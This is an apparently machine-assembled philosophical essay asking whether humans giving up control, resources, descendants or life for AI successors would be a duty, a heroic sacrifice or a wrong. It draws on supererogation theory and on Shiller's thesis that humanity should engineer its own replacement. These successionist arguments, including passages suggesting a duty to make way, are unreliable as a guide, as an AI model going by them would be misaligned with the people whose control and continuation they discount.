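# Stepping aside for AI successors: heroic sacrifice or duty?

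## What stepping aside means, and what lies beyond duty

Stepping aside for AI successors means giving up control, resources, descendants or life so that artificial beings or civilisations can take humanity's place. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be good, or at least acceptable, if the successors were worthy of it. If they would live better lives than humans do, or build a better civilisation, people might have a duty to give way to them. Giving way might instead be admirable but not owed to anyone, or it might be wrong.

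Stepping aside for AI successors could be a duty, a heroic sacrifice or a wrong, and each has an ordinary counterpart. Repaying a debt is a duty. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does something admirable that nobody could have demanded of him. A trustee who gives a child's inheritance to a needier stranger does wrong, however much good the money does. Which of these cases stepping aside resembles depends on what people give up, who bears the loss, who gains, and whether the people giving it up had any right to do so.

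### Four things to give up

Giving up control means letting artificial systems make the decisions that shape the future, while people live on, perhaps in comfort, under arrangements they no longer control. Giving up resources means turning over land, energy, money or computing power that people could have used. People can survive this too, but with less. Giving up descendants means having no children, or too few to keep the species going, so that the successors inherit by default. Nobody dies sooner as a result. Giving up life means that people who exist now die earlier than they otherwise would.

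People could give up their lives, stop having children, or hand over control without doing the other two. A population could stop having children but keep full control until its last member died, or hand over every decision and continue to raise families. The losses also fall on different people. Someone who gives up their own life bears that loss themselves, while a leader who signs away a country's control passes most of the loss to others, including people not yet born. People disagree about whether universal childlessness would harm anyone besides those who wanted children.

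### Duty, permission and supererogation

A duty is something a person morally must do, so failing to do it without an excuse is wrong. Archer, in *Heroic Supererogation*, gives paying taxes and keeping promises as examples. Archer says two signs of a duty are that other people can reasonably demand it and can rightly blame whoever fails to do it. An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong. Many permissible acts, such as choosing mint ice cream over vanilla, have no moral importance. Others are not duties but are morally better than something else the person could permissibly have done. Philosophers call these supererogatory, from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes.

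The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) gives the example of driving a friend to the airport in the middle of the night. A woman who does this is being kind, but she would do nothing wrong by staying in bed and letting him call a taxi. If she has promised to drive him, she must do it, even though she did not have to offer. She also may not take a neighbour's car without asking, because although the ride would help her friend just as much, the burden would fall on the neighbour.

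Such acts have long puzzled philosophers. If one act is better than another, there seem to be stronger reasons for doing it, and it is hard to see how anyone could be free to ignore them. The puzzle rests on the principle that people ought to do whatever is good, known as the good-ought tie-up. Those who accept it without qualification deny that supererogation exists. The eighteenth-century utilitarian William Godwin denied it because he held that promoting the overall good is the only moral duty. On his view, if the future of AI successors would be better overall, people must step aside, and those who do so are only doing their duty.

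Against this, the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) points out that value comes in degrees while duty is all or nothing, so a theory of morality may need two sets of concepts. Schools make a similar distinction when they give extra credit for optional work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the word "ought" is ambiguous. It can express a recommendation, as when we tell a friend she ought to see an exhibition, or it may express an obligation, as when we tell a professor he ought to attend a faculty meeting. Proof that a future full of successors would be best supports recommending that people step aside, but a duty to do so also requires a reason why these particular people must bring that future about. The Stanford encyclopedia concludes that no side in the general dispute has a decisive argument.

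### Heyd's conditions

Heyd (1995), in *Obligation and Supererogation*, sets four conditions for an act to be supererogatory:

1. It is neither a duty nor forbidden.
2. Leaving it undone is not wrong and deserves no punishment or criticism, even of an informal kind.
3. It is morally good, both for the results the agent intends and because it goes beyond duty.
4. The agent does it voluntarily, for the sake of someone else's good.

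Heyd, writing about medicine, grants that giving blood may be a moral duty even if no law should enforce it, but he considers giving a kidney, which does not grow back, typically saintly or heroic.

Archer finds wide agreement on only two features of supererogatory acts: they are optional, and they are better than the least that morality demands. Philosophers dispute much of the rest of Heyd's list. Some drop the requirement of an altruistic motive. That requirement would matter if a person made way for machines out of contempt for humanity. The machines might gain as much from her as from a loving donor, but Heyd would not call her act supererogatory. Contract theorists such as David Richards also dispute Heyd's second condition. They think that people who omit these acts do deserve informal criticism, and that society merely has good reason not to punish them.

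Philosophers also disagree about whether going beyond duty has a value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an imaginary world in which every good act is a duty and everyone does their duty with ease. Heyd's allies think such a world would lack the freedom to give what one does not owe. Others see no loss in it. For AI successors, the question is whether humanity would do something finer by stepping aside freely than by doing so because it was obliged to, if the results were identical.

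### Four tests for giving way

Heyd's account does not cover AI successors, but extending these conditions to them gives four tests. The act must make things better, it must not be required, it must be permissible, and it must give up only what is the giver's to give.

Under a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Benn, a supererogatory act must be better than some permissible alternative and at least as good as every permissible alternative that demands no more of the person acting. The second condition rules out a sacrifice if an act that demands less would be better. If people could do more for the successors by living on and working beside them, dying for them would not be supererogatory, even if the gesture was sincere and helped them.

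It also matters what "better" means. Benn's comparison concerns what is better for a particular beneficiary, and a rescuer may lose more than the person she rescues gains. Arguments for giving way to AI usually appeal instead to impartial value, meaning how good an outcome is when nobody's interests get extra weight because of who they are. These two standards can give very different results when the successors do not exist yet, because beings who are never made lose nothing, whereas the soldier's comrades already exist and can be saved.

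Whether someone is required to give way depends on any promises already made and, on many accounts, on how much they would lose. Whether they are permitted to is a separate question, because a generous act can break some other duty. A father who gives away the food his children need has failed them, however much good it does elsewhere. Extreme self-sacrifice might be wrong even for a volunteer with no dependants, since Kant thought it might violate duties people have to themselves.

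The test of ownership comes from Heyd's requirement that the act be voluntary, since a person can volunteer only her own losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is absurd to force anyone into a supererogatory act, however good the results, and hard to see how a government could sacrifice itself at all. Whether an act is permissible does not settle whose sacrifice it is. A state may be within its rights when it taxes its citizens to help strangers, but the citizens still make the sacrifice.

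Stepping aside is supererogatory if it passes all four tests. If it passes the other three but morality already demands it, it is a duty, and if it breaks a more important duty, it is wrong. If most of the loss falls on people who never agreed to it, the decision may conceivably be defensible, but it is not a heroic sacrifice by those who made it.

### What would count as humanity ending

If enough people gave up their lives or the chance to have descendants, the human species would end. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of human extinction, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as others separate dying from being dead. The process could be as violent as a war or as quiet as a century in which nobody has children, but either way no people would remain. Humanity might leave nothing behind, or it might leave successors.

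Whether stepping aside for successors would end humanity depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from the dictionary sense, all living human beings collectively, and finds it insufficient. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies would survive, but complex language, science and art would be gone, and many people would say that humanity was gone too. They might say the same if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman, who could never rebuild the population, or if every human life became wretched.

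Such cases suggest that humanity consists in what humans can do and how well they live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. By these definitions, machines that reasoned, made discoveries and flourished could continue humanity after the last human had died.

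Finneron-Burns rejects that result. She concludes that humanity is human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if artificial intelligence or uploads (minds transferred from brains to computers) replaced people, even if the machines could do everything humans can. She draws on Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. Which species does the thinking may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but people feel kinship with their own kind.

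This is a partial reason, meaning that people have it because of their own ties and others need not share it. It explains well why humans would lose something by being replaced. It gives much weaker support to her further claim that the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction, because a lack of kinship with certain minds does not show that their happiness has no value.

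The size of the sacrifice depends on the definition. If artificial heirs count as humanity continuing, as they do on Bostrom's definition, then people who have no children and leave the Earth to machines resemble parents who make way for their offspring, and much of what seemed lost is passed on. On Finneron-Burns's definition, they give up humanity itself. An individual who dies loses the same amount on either definition. A smaller sacrifice is less heroic and harder to justify refusing. Anyone who adopts Bostrom's definition to make replacement look less terrible therefore weakens one of the main grounds for saying that nobody is obliged to step aside. Neither Bostrom nor Finneron-Burns draws this conclusion, but it follows if the size of the sacrifice is what keeps heroic acts from being duties.

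### Three families of views on extinction

Torres sorts views on extinction into three families, which can be compared using two imaginary worlds. One has 11 billion people and the other has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first and none in the second. Equivalence views hold that the two catastrophes are equally bad, because extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out involves suffering, early death or other ordinary harms. On these views, there would be nothing to regret if everyone freely chose to have no children. Further-loss views hold that the second catastrophe is far worse, because it also prevents all the happiness, art and science that might have followed. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who believe this condemn killing as a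 means of extinction. Torres favours an equivalence view, with qualifications.

People who usually agree about human extinction may disagree about AI successors. Further-loss theorists tend to oppose extinction most firmly, but one who values happiness and science wherever they occur may find little missing from a world in which machines have both. Torres observes that two people can agree that human extinction must not happen while one of them is working to create the species that would replace ours. An equivalence theorist would condemn a violent replacement because of the deaths it involved, however good the successors were. A pro-extinctionist who wants suffering to stop has no reason to welcome successors that can suffer.

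Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, grants that this overview may help introduce the debate but objects to nearly everything around it. He complains that Torres claims, without properly reviewing the literature, that philosophers lack a robust framework for the subject, and never explains why these three positions are the main ones. The first complaint has some force against Torres's claims about what "most" pro-extinctionists think. The three-way division is easier to defend, because being extinct must be worse than carrying on, better, or neither, and the three positions roughly match those answers.

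Vilaça also objects to the label "digital eugenics", which Torres applied to a paper by Vilaça and his colleague Lavazza. The pair assumed that human extinction was already on its way and irreversible, and asked what silicon-based heir could carry on as much human value as possible. Nobody steps aside in that scenario, because the heirs would take a place that humans were about to lose anyway.

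## One volunteer, on the model of the soldier who falls on a grenade

In the simplest case of stepping aside, one adult with no dependants decides for themselves to give up their life or their share of resources. Philosophers have written a good deal about such volunteers, though mostly about those who save other humans. The modern discussion began in 1958 with "Saints and Heroes", an essay by the British philosopher J. O. Urmson.

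### Urmson's soldier

Urmson imagines a squad of soldiers practising with live hand grenades. A grenade slips from one soldier's hand and rolls along the ground near the squad. One of the soldiers throws himself on it, protecting the others with his body, and dies.

Moral theories of the time sorted acts into duties, wrongs and matters of indifference. The soldier's act is neither wrong nor indifferent, so on that scheme it would have to be a duty. Urmson argued that it is not, because nobody could reasonably demand it of the soldier and nobody could have blamed him for staying where he was. The rest of the squad stayed where they were, and nobody thinks they failed in their duty.

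An act can be courageous without going beyond duty. Archer recalls another of Urmson's heroes, a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city. The doctor owes his patients his care, so he does his duty by staying, though most doctors would flee. Someone who kept a promise to make way for an AI successor, despite terrible personal loss, would resemble the doctor more than the soldier.

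### The paradox, and the answer from cost

Suppose the soldier has five comrades. He could save five lives by giving up his own, which favours jumping, yet he seems free to take cover. Philosophers call the general puzzle of how the best act can fail to be a duty the paradox of supererogation. The puzzle is most acute for heroic acts, because the more good an act does, the stronger the case for calling it a duty.

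The most popular explanation for why such an act goes beyond duty is the sacrifice it requires. If the soldier could have smothered the grenade by kicking a sandbag over it, doing so would have been his duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be duties if they involved no loss or risk to the agent. Archer doesn't think sacrifice explains every case of supererogation, but he thinks it is the best explanation of heroic ones, since most of them would be duties if they were safe.

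Samuel Scheffler made the idea more exact in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He gives everyone an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give their own life and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. His reason is that people naturally care about their own lives far more than those lives count in an impartial ranking of outcomes, and a reasonable morality can take account of that fact. The extra weight has a limit. If M is the number by which people may multiply their own losses, a person may decline to bring about the best outcome as long as

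impartial good forgone ≤ M × the person's own loss.

Suppose the soldier can save himself by diving behind a wall, and count each life as 1. If he jumps on the grenade, five people live and one dies, so refusing forgoes a net good of 5 − 1 = 4. His own loss if he jumps is 1, so he may refuse if M is at least 4. If M were 3, he would have a duty to jump. If M were 10, he could refuse to die for up to eleven comrades, but not for twelve. Even when he may refuse, he doesn't have to use the extra weight, so he is also free to jump, which would be better than what morality demands.

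Scheffler did not say how large M is, and it is hard to see how to determine it. The formula's result also depends heavily on what would happen to the soldier otherwise. If there is no wall and the grenade will kill him wherever he stands, he loses nothing by falling on it, and the formula makes jumping a duty. If he has an illness that leaves him only a hundredth as much life as each of his comrades, he forgoes 4.99 by refusing and would lose only 0.01 by jumping, so he may refuse only if M is at least 499. These results are plausible, though few people would blame a doomed man who didn't think of jumping in time. They imply that a dying volunteer can have a duty to do what would be heroic for a young one.

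Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that such a prerogative allows too much. Suppose the soldier pushes a comrade onto the grenade instead of jumping himself. One person dies either way, so the outcome is no worse and the prerogative permits the push. Anyone who accepts the prerogative therefore needs a separate rule against harming others to protect oneself. With that rule, a person could be free to refuse to die for an AI successor and still have no right to destroy one.

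Douglas Portmore argues that the soldier's wish to go on living is a good reason for action, though not a moral one, and that such reasons can stop moral reasons from imposing a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this kind of theory encourages people to act irrationally. That would follow only if the soldier's reasons for staying alive outweighed his reasons for jumping. If neither set of reasons is decisive, he can reasonably choose either.

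### Going beyond the minimum

Horgan and Timmons (2010) answer the paradox without appealing to sacrifice. In their view, some moral reasons give an act merit without requiring anyone to do it. In their example, Olivia offers to go to a baseball game with her neighbour Mary, a keen fan who has recently lost her husband. In one version, Olivia already has a spare ticket, so taking Mary involves no sacrifice. Horgan and Timmons think the offer is still more than she owes.

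Benn disagrees in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost* (2017). Benn calls the least costly permissible act "the bare minimum", and defines an optional act as a permissible act that costs, or risks costing, the agent more than that. If Olivia may either give the ticket away or leave it at home, and neither costs her anything, neither goes beyond the minimum.

Benn has comparative costs in mind. Someone who finds £20 in the street, with no owner in sight, and gives £10 to charity ends up richer than before, but she has still borne a cost if she could permissibly have kept it all. Similarly, a person made rich by AI could go beyond her duty by giving half of her new wealth to an artificial successor, even though she would still be better off than she had ever been. Comparative cost also allows small kindnesses, not only extreme sacrifices, to count as supererogatory.

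Benn's account does not establish whether the soldier may take cover. She uses the size of the sacrifice to separate the minimum from what goes beyond it, and she allows that duty itself might sometimes demand enormous sacrifices. Some other principle, such as Scheffler's prerogative, has to establish that taking cover is permissible. If it is, jumping is optional because it involves a greater sacrifice.

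The dispute over Olivia's ticket matters for gifts that require no sacrifice. Suppose a woman with no heirs leaves her money to an artificial being. She will be dead when the money changes hands, so she gives up little unless she cared where it went. For Horgan and Timmons, the bequest could still be more than she owed, but for Benn it would be no more than the minimum if every permissible will required the same sacrifice from her.

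### The case for saying that the best is always a duty

Some philosophers do not accept that the soldier went beyond his duty. Pybus, in *'Saints and Heroes'*, a reply to Urmson's paper of the same title, denies that any act is supererogatory. Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, defend the same conclusion under the name of moral perfectionism, the view that the best possible act is always obligatory, though several acts may tie for best.

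Fritts and Miller argue, in part, that the main moral theories have no natural place for going beyond duty. For a strict Kantian, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, so an act outside duty would have none. For a standard utilitarian, our duty is to produce the best results, which leaves nothing better to do. Some virtue theorists say that an act is right if it hits the target a virtue sets, and that a person can do more than enough to hit it. Fritts and Miller ask why the target should include anything less than the most virtuous act available. They do not claim this survey is conclusive, and they grant that philosophers can adjust each theory to make room for supererogation, but they doubt there is a good reason to do so.

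The usual reason for thinking the soldier's act goes beyond duty is intuition, which Fritts and Miller try to explain away. They argue that we admire the soldier because he was selfless and nobody forced him, and both would be true even if he had a duty to jump. An extreme demand can excuse people who fail to meet it, so we do not blame the comrades who held back. We also tend to overrate our own goodness, which helps explain why we favour a standard we already meet. Fritts and Miller also wonder how anyone could know where duty stops if it does not require the best act.

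Rebecca Stangl gave Fritts and Miller an everyday counterexample. Her sister has agreed to pick her up from the airport at eight in the evening, but Stangl carelessly misses her flight and arrives at two in the morning. If her sister still comes, she seems to do something better than the eight o'clock trip would have been, and more than she owed. Fritts and Miller reply that coming is the best act in both situations, and that the later trip is more admirable only because it is more selfless. Their reply explains why the later trip deserves more praise, but it does not show that the sister would be wrong to tell Stangl to take a taxi.

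On their view, the soldier who takes cover may be blameless, but he still does wrong. Horgan and Timmons consider what Olivia would say if her husband asked why she had not phoned Mary. She might answer that she didn't feel like it, which explains her conduct but doesn't excuse it, and nobody would think she needed an excuse. This reply works better for a baseball game than for a grenade, since a soldier who took cover while five friends died might feel that he had a lot to answer for.

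The objection about where duty stops is weaker than it looks. Nobody can say exactly what M is, but nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult either, and the difference between children and adults is still real. Perfectionists face the same problem, because if extreme demands excuse people, a demand must become extreme at some point, and that point is no easier to find than the limit of duty.

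Perfectionism would remove the middle position on AI successors, as Godwin's utilitarianism does, but this does not mean that perfectionists must favour stepping aside. Fritts and Miller do not tie their view to any particular account of what is good, and they allow that a perfect life might consist largely of ordinary activities directed at particular goals and callings.

### Heroes who say they did their duty

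People who have risked their lives for others, as Urmson's soldier did, often deny that it was optional. John Weidner helped Jews escape from the Nazis as a member of the Dutch resistance, and the Gestapo beat him severely. Asked whether he had done something extraordinarily good, he said, "I did my duty. That is all." Magda Trocmé and her neighbours in the French village of Le Chambon, who hid Jews from the Nazis, said much the same. Philip Hallie, who interviewed the villagers, found that almost all of them drew back when he praised them. They told him they had done what had to be done, and asked who else could have helped.

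Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay conclude that the heroes, not the admiring onlookers, are right. Heroes have shown better moral judgement than most of us, so it would be odd to admire them as moral examples and then correct them on this point. If so, Urmson's category is empty or nearly empty. Archer sets out three other ways to read what heroes say.

These heroes may be mistaken about their duty, either out of modesty or because, as Archer and Michael Ridge suggest, they identify so closely with their moral aims that they no longer separate what morality requires from what they themselves care about most. Or they may be describing what Bernard Williams called a moral incapacity rather than a duty. This is an inability to act otherwise that comes from a person's character, and it puts no obligation on anyone with a different character. Raoul Wallenberg, who saved Jews in Hungary, said that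 he had no choice, because he could never have gone home to Stockholm without knowing that he had done everything possible. Heroes may also really have duties that other people lack. Vanessa Carbonell argues that those who know more about others' need may owe more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that heroes who say they had to act would probably not say that everyone else in their position had to. If so, their testimony gives little support to Hale and Finlay, who need a duty that binds people in general. Williams's reading fits Wallenberg's words well but Weidner's less well, since Weidner did use the word "duty". The villagers' question about who else could have helped suggests a more ordinary explanation, that they were there and nobody else was.

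None of these writers was writing about AI, but their arguments apply to anyone who gives up her life or resources for artificial successors and then says that she had to. She might be sincere, and other people might still learn nothing from her statement about what they owe. She would also find it harder than Trocmé did to claim that nobody else could help, since successors could draw on the resources of billions of people.

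### What the volunteer has to intend

Heyd says that a supererogatory act must be meant to benefit someone else. Archer examines this condition in another paper, *Supererogation and The Intentions of The Agent*, with the example of two women who each send a large sum to a charity and save hundreds of people from starvation. Julie meant to help, but Jane was moving money between her own accounts, typed in the wrong details and wants the money back. Only Julie has done anything meritorious, so intention must matter somehow.

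Intentions differ from motives. Suppose a candidate for mayor pulls a drowning child from a river because the rescue will win her votes. She intends to save the child, since her plan depends on it, but not for the child's sake. Heyd's condition concerns only the intention, which he regards as part of the act, whereas a motive affects how we judge the person. Archer agrees. Someone who deliberately pays her taxes has done her duty even if she did it only from fear of prison, and he thinks we should judge acts beyond duty the same way.

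A person who makes way for machines out of contempt for humanity therefore still meets Heyd's condition if she intends the machines to benefit.

Archer nevertheless finds Heyd's condition too narrow, and would require a moral intention instead of an altruistic one. Some people might step aside for AI successors so that science or art could advance beyond human ability, without thinking of any particular being who would be better off. Their act would not be supererogatory under Heyd's rule, however much they gave up, but it could be under Archer's if advancing science or art is a moral aim.

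### Whether a willing volunteer loses anything

Self-sacrifice means knowingly and voluntarily accepting a serious loss to oneself for the sake of something else. Some heroes do not seem to meet this definition. Samuel and Pearl Oliner studied people who rescued Jews during the Second World War and found many who felt a strong inner satisfaction at what they had done, and many who said they could never have forgiven themselves for doing nothing. If these rescuers were better off for having acted, they sacrificed nothing, and a loss to themselves can no longer explain why they were free to refuse.

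Mark Overvold raised a more general form of the problem in 1980. Many philosophers and economists have thought that a person's good consists in getting what she most wants when she knows the relevant facts. But someone who acts freely and with full knowledge does what she most wants, so on this view every such act is the best one for her, and self-sacrifice is impossible. A soldier who dies to save his comrades because he wants them to live more than he wants to live himself would be no worse off for dying.

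An argument that leads to that conclusion must have a flaw. Overvold's remedy is to count only desires about a person's own life towards that person's good. The soldier's desire that his comrades live is not about his own life, because they could go on living whether or not he existed, so fulfilling it does not make his life go better. Another remedy is to say that years of life, friendship and achievement are good for people whatever they want. On either account the soldier loses a great deal. Guilt does not change this much, because avoiding it would cancel the loss only if his life afterwards would not have been worth living.

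This point is especially important for people who want AI to inherit the future. Suppose an enthusiast wants artificial successors to flourish more than she wants to stay alive. If satisfying that desire cancelled her loss, Scheffler's formula would give her no ground for refusing to die for them. Only the keenest people would then have a duty to die, while reluctant people could refuse. Overvold's remedy avoids this strange result, because the successors could flourish without her. The case is less clear if she wants to be remembered as a founder of their civilisation, because that desire is about herself.

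Heroic acts may also be optional for reasons other than what the hero stands to lose. Michael Ferry holds that duties depend on what it is worth holding people to account for, and others have added that people may behave worse if we demand too much of them. On that view, even an enthusiast who would lose nothing by stepping aside might have no duty to do it, because a practice of demanding it could do more harm than good.

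Overvold insisted that an act counts as self-sacrifice only if the person actually suffers the loss. Benn replies that risk is enough for supererogation, whether or not it is enough for self-sacrifice. As M. W. Jackson put it, if only actual losses counted, "there could only be dead heroes". In 2007 Wesley Autrey jumped onto the tracks of the New York subway to save a man who had fallen, and held him down between the rails while a train stopped above them. Both men survived, and nobody thinks less of Autrey for surviving.

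### A volunteer for an AI successor

Extending these accounts to artificial beings takes some care, because a person could give up her life or her share for them in several ways. The closest to Urmson's case is a rescue. Suppose that five artificial minds run on machines in a burning building, that no copies exist, and that a woman with no dependants can save them only by going in and dying there. If their lives matter as much as hers, the calculation is the same as the soldier's, and she may refuse if M is at least 4. Urmson's two reasons also apply, since nobody could reasonably demand that she go in, and nobody could blame her for staying outside.

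Unlike the soldier, who can be sure that his comrades have lives to lose, she does not know whether the machines feel anything. If there is an even chance that the five do, the expected gain from saving them is 2.5 lives against the one she gives up, and the expected net good forgone by refusing falls to 1.5 lives. If the chance is below one in five, her death would be expected to do more harm than good. She might still be brave, but her act would not be supererogatory, because it would no longer be better than staying outside.

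In most cases of stepping aside there is no fire. An artificial successor exists and is in no danger, but it would live better if it had her share of energy, land or money. Suppose that handing over part of that share would cost her a tenth of a life's worth of good and bring the successor three tenths. By refusing she forgoes 0.2, and her loss would be 0.1, so she may refuse if M is at least 2. A small gift can become a duty while a much larger one remains optional, because what counts is the ratio between the good she could do and her own loss. (Very large ratios raise problems of their own, which come up with digital minds that gain far more from resources than humans do.)

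It is also unclear how her death would help. The soldier's body is the only thing between the grenade and his comrades, whereas a living person can hand over almost anything a successor could use. Dying would do more for the successor only if it needed a resource that only her death would release, and such cases are likely to be rare.

The volunteer also has more time than the soldier, who must decide within seconds or his comrades will die. She can usually wait, learn more about the successor, and see whether someone else could help while giving up less. Waiting is especially valuable if volunteering means dying, since she could not change her mind if the successor turned out badly. The soldier's ties to his comrades give him personal reasons to jump. Most people would not have such ties to an artificial being unless they had built it or lived with it for years. A volunteer's closest ties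 are likely to be to other humans, who would lose her.

The comparison is weakest when the successors do not exist yet, because beings who are never made lose nothing if someone refuses to step aside. If creating a happy life counts as doing good, there may still be a reason to make them, and the calculation gives much the same result as before. But if only gains to those who will exist anyway count, a woman who gave up her share to bring a successor into existence would produce no benefit that counts.

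## Shiller's proposal to replace humanity gradually

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people should let the human species die out so that the Earth's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. People would keep their own lives but give up descendants, along with the land, energy and materials those descendants would have used. The creatures meant to benefit do not exist yet.

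### The argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with whatever morally relevant features they choose, including consciousness, a capacity for happiness, creativity, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. He admits that artificial consciousness is controversial and does not try to prove it possible. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, since an intelligent being need not have them. We age, fall ill, want things we can never have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped our bodies for survival rather than well-being.

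Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids people to improve their own lives when doing so would lower the well-being of future generations by far more. Most people accept the second principle, since they think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain.

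Shiller then looks for a difference that would let someone accept the principle against harming the future but reject the principle in favour of improving it. He considers the distinction between doing harm and allowing it highly suspect, and intentions can't supply the difference because neither principle depends on them. Choices that affect the distant future also affect who will be born, so they rarely raise or lower any particular person's well-being. This undermines a third possible difference, that harming people lowers their well-being while failing to help them leaves it unchanged. When applied to the distant future, a rule against lowering well-being can only be a rule against choosing the future with less of it, which amounts to a rule in favour of choosing the future with more.

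He adds that almost every large policy does some good and some harm in the long run. If only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything. This argument shows that benefits to future generations must count for something, but not that they must count as much as harms. Someone who counted a benefit half as much as an equal harm could still approve of many mixed policies.

Shiller also draws on procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would live better than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child, and Shiller thinks being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He prefers his own principle because it covers all later generations, so the advantages of a lasting utopia would keep adding up.

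Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, points out that Savulescu's duty binds only people who are going to have children. This limits the parallel, because the duty gives a childless couple no reason to build a machine. But Rueda thinks that humanity as a whole meets the condition, since most people want it to have descendants of some kind.

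From these premises Shiller draws the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He argues that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should engineer humanity's extinction and devote its resources to creating and sustaining those creatures. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that the creatures should replace all other animals too, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

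### How far the proposal goes

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who do not want it, and he does not ask anyone to kill themselves. Artificial children could take the place of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He thinks the final generation need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial children for company, though people born during the decline would have had no say in it.

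Shiller says that he is "neither affirming nor denying" an obligation, and that people who did not replace themselves might do nothing wrong. He thinks nobody should be barred from having children, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to each person. He claims only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for humans to do as a species, which could describe a supererogatory act or a duty equally well.

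Shiller's wording elsewhere is less neutral. He says there is something selfish about the fear of being replaced, and that engineering our own extinction may be the ethically responsible thing to do. People usually call someone selfish for keeping what they ought to share, so the word suggests that stepping aside is a duty rather than a heroic sacrifice.

### Three objections he answers

Shiller first considers the objection that human imperfections give life depth, since achievements mean little without difficulty. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles would do them good, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that financial security will mean more to them later.

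People might instead use medicine and genetics to perfect themselves. Shiller expects designing good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed to be repaired. That forecast could be wrong, but his other reply does not depend on it. Even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space, so the same resources might support many more artificial lives.

Finally, humans might be worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as pandas and gorillas are. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities. Strictly speaking, the species would then survive. But this reply leaves out the kinship that Finneron-Burns thinks people feel with other humans, which is different from valuing diversity. Shiller treats such attachment as a bias, like favouring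 one's own race or sex.

He grants that readers may take the whole argument as a reductio, a proof that at least one of its assumptions is false.

### The low-cost dilemma

Shiller takes no position on whether replacement is obligatory, which leads to a problem he does not discuss. Good acts are usually considered optional because of the sacrifice they require, but his principle applies only when existing people would sacrifice comparatively little. Without that reason to call it optional, replacement looks like a duty, as kicking a sandbag over the grenade would have been. People may be free to refuse a replacement that requires a large sacrifice, but the principle then no longer gives them a reason to accept it.

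Existing people's losses could be small enough for the principle to apply and still large enough to excuse them from following it. Suppose the principle applies whenever future generations would gain at least ten times what existing people lose, and M, the number by which people may multiply their own losses under Scheffler's prerogative, is 100. If future generations would gain fifty times what existing people lose, replacement would be recommended under the principle but optional under the prerogative.

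This middle ground shrinks as the successors' future gets longer. If existing people are treated as one person who would lose 5 units of well-being, and each generation of successors would be 2 units better off than the human generation it replaced, then refusing forgoes a net good of 2n − 5 over n generations. With M at 100, people may refuse as long as this is no more than 500, so they could turn down a future of 252 generations but not one of 253. Shiller hopes for a perpetual utopia, and the longer it would last, the harder it is to maintain that people have no duty to make way for it.

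Shiller's defence of his principle also suggests a duty. He starts by claiming that it is wrong to impoverish future generations for a small gain, and says he can find no good way to distinguish this from failing to enrich them. If there is no difference, failing to enrich them is wrong too. He can remain neutral only if the reasons to benefit future generations are weaker than the reasons not to harm them, but he argues against any significant difference in strength.

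Rueda, who writes about genetically enhanced descendants rather than machines, accepts that a strong enough commitment to impartial beneficence would make extinction a duty. But moving to a new species could divide societies and draw money away from urgent problems such as poverty, for the sake of beings who may never arrive and whose values nobody can predict. He concludes that bringing on our extinction would be supererogatory at best, and that these objections give people good reason to reject the whole programme.

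Replacing humanity with artificial successors could also bring most of those losses, so it is doubtful that the total loss would be small. People who wanted children would also lose one of the most important things in their lives. Shiller finds no weighty justification for wanting humans always to exist, but a woman who longs for a child and goes without one suffers a loss whether or not she can justify her longing. Someone who never wanted children loses much less. The half of the dilemma that assumes small losses might therefore apply to him and the other half to her.

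### A right that does not depend on cost

Reproductive autonomy offers one way out of the dilemma. In *Supererogatory Spandrels*, Benn argues that many acts beyond duty are by-products of other moral commitments, including people's rights. Suppose a medical student asks to examine a hospital patient. The examination would take five minutes and teach the student a great deal. But the patient has the right to decide, so agreeing would be generous and not obligatory. If people have the same right to decide whether to have children, then going without children for the successors' sake could be optional, however small the sacrifice.

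Some rights only protect people from interference. A man may have a right to shout insults at a football referee, in the sense that nobody may lock him up for it, and still behave badly by doing it. If the right to have children is of this kind, nobody may prevent couples from having them, but it could still be wrong for couples to do so. Shiller seems to have a stronger right in mind, since he speaks of a final moral licence, but he says only that people might have it and does not argue that they do.

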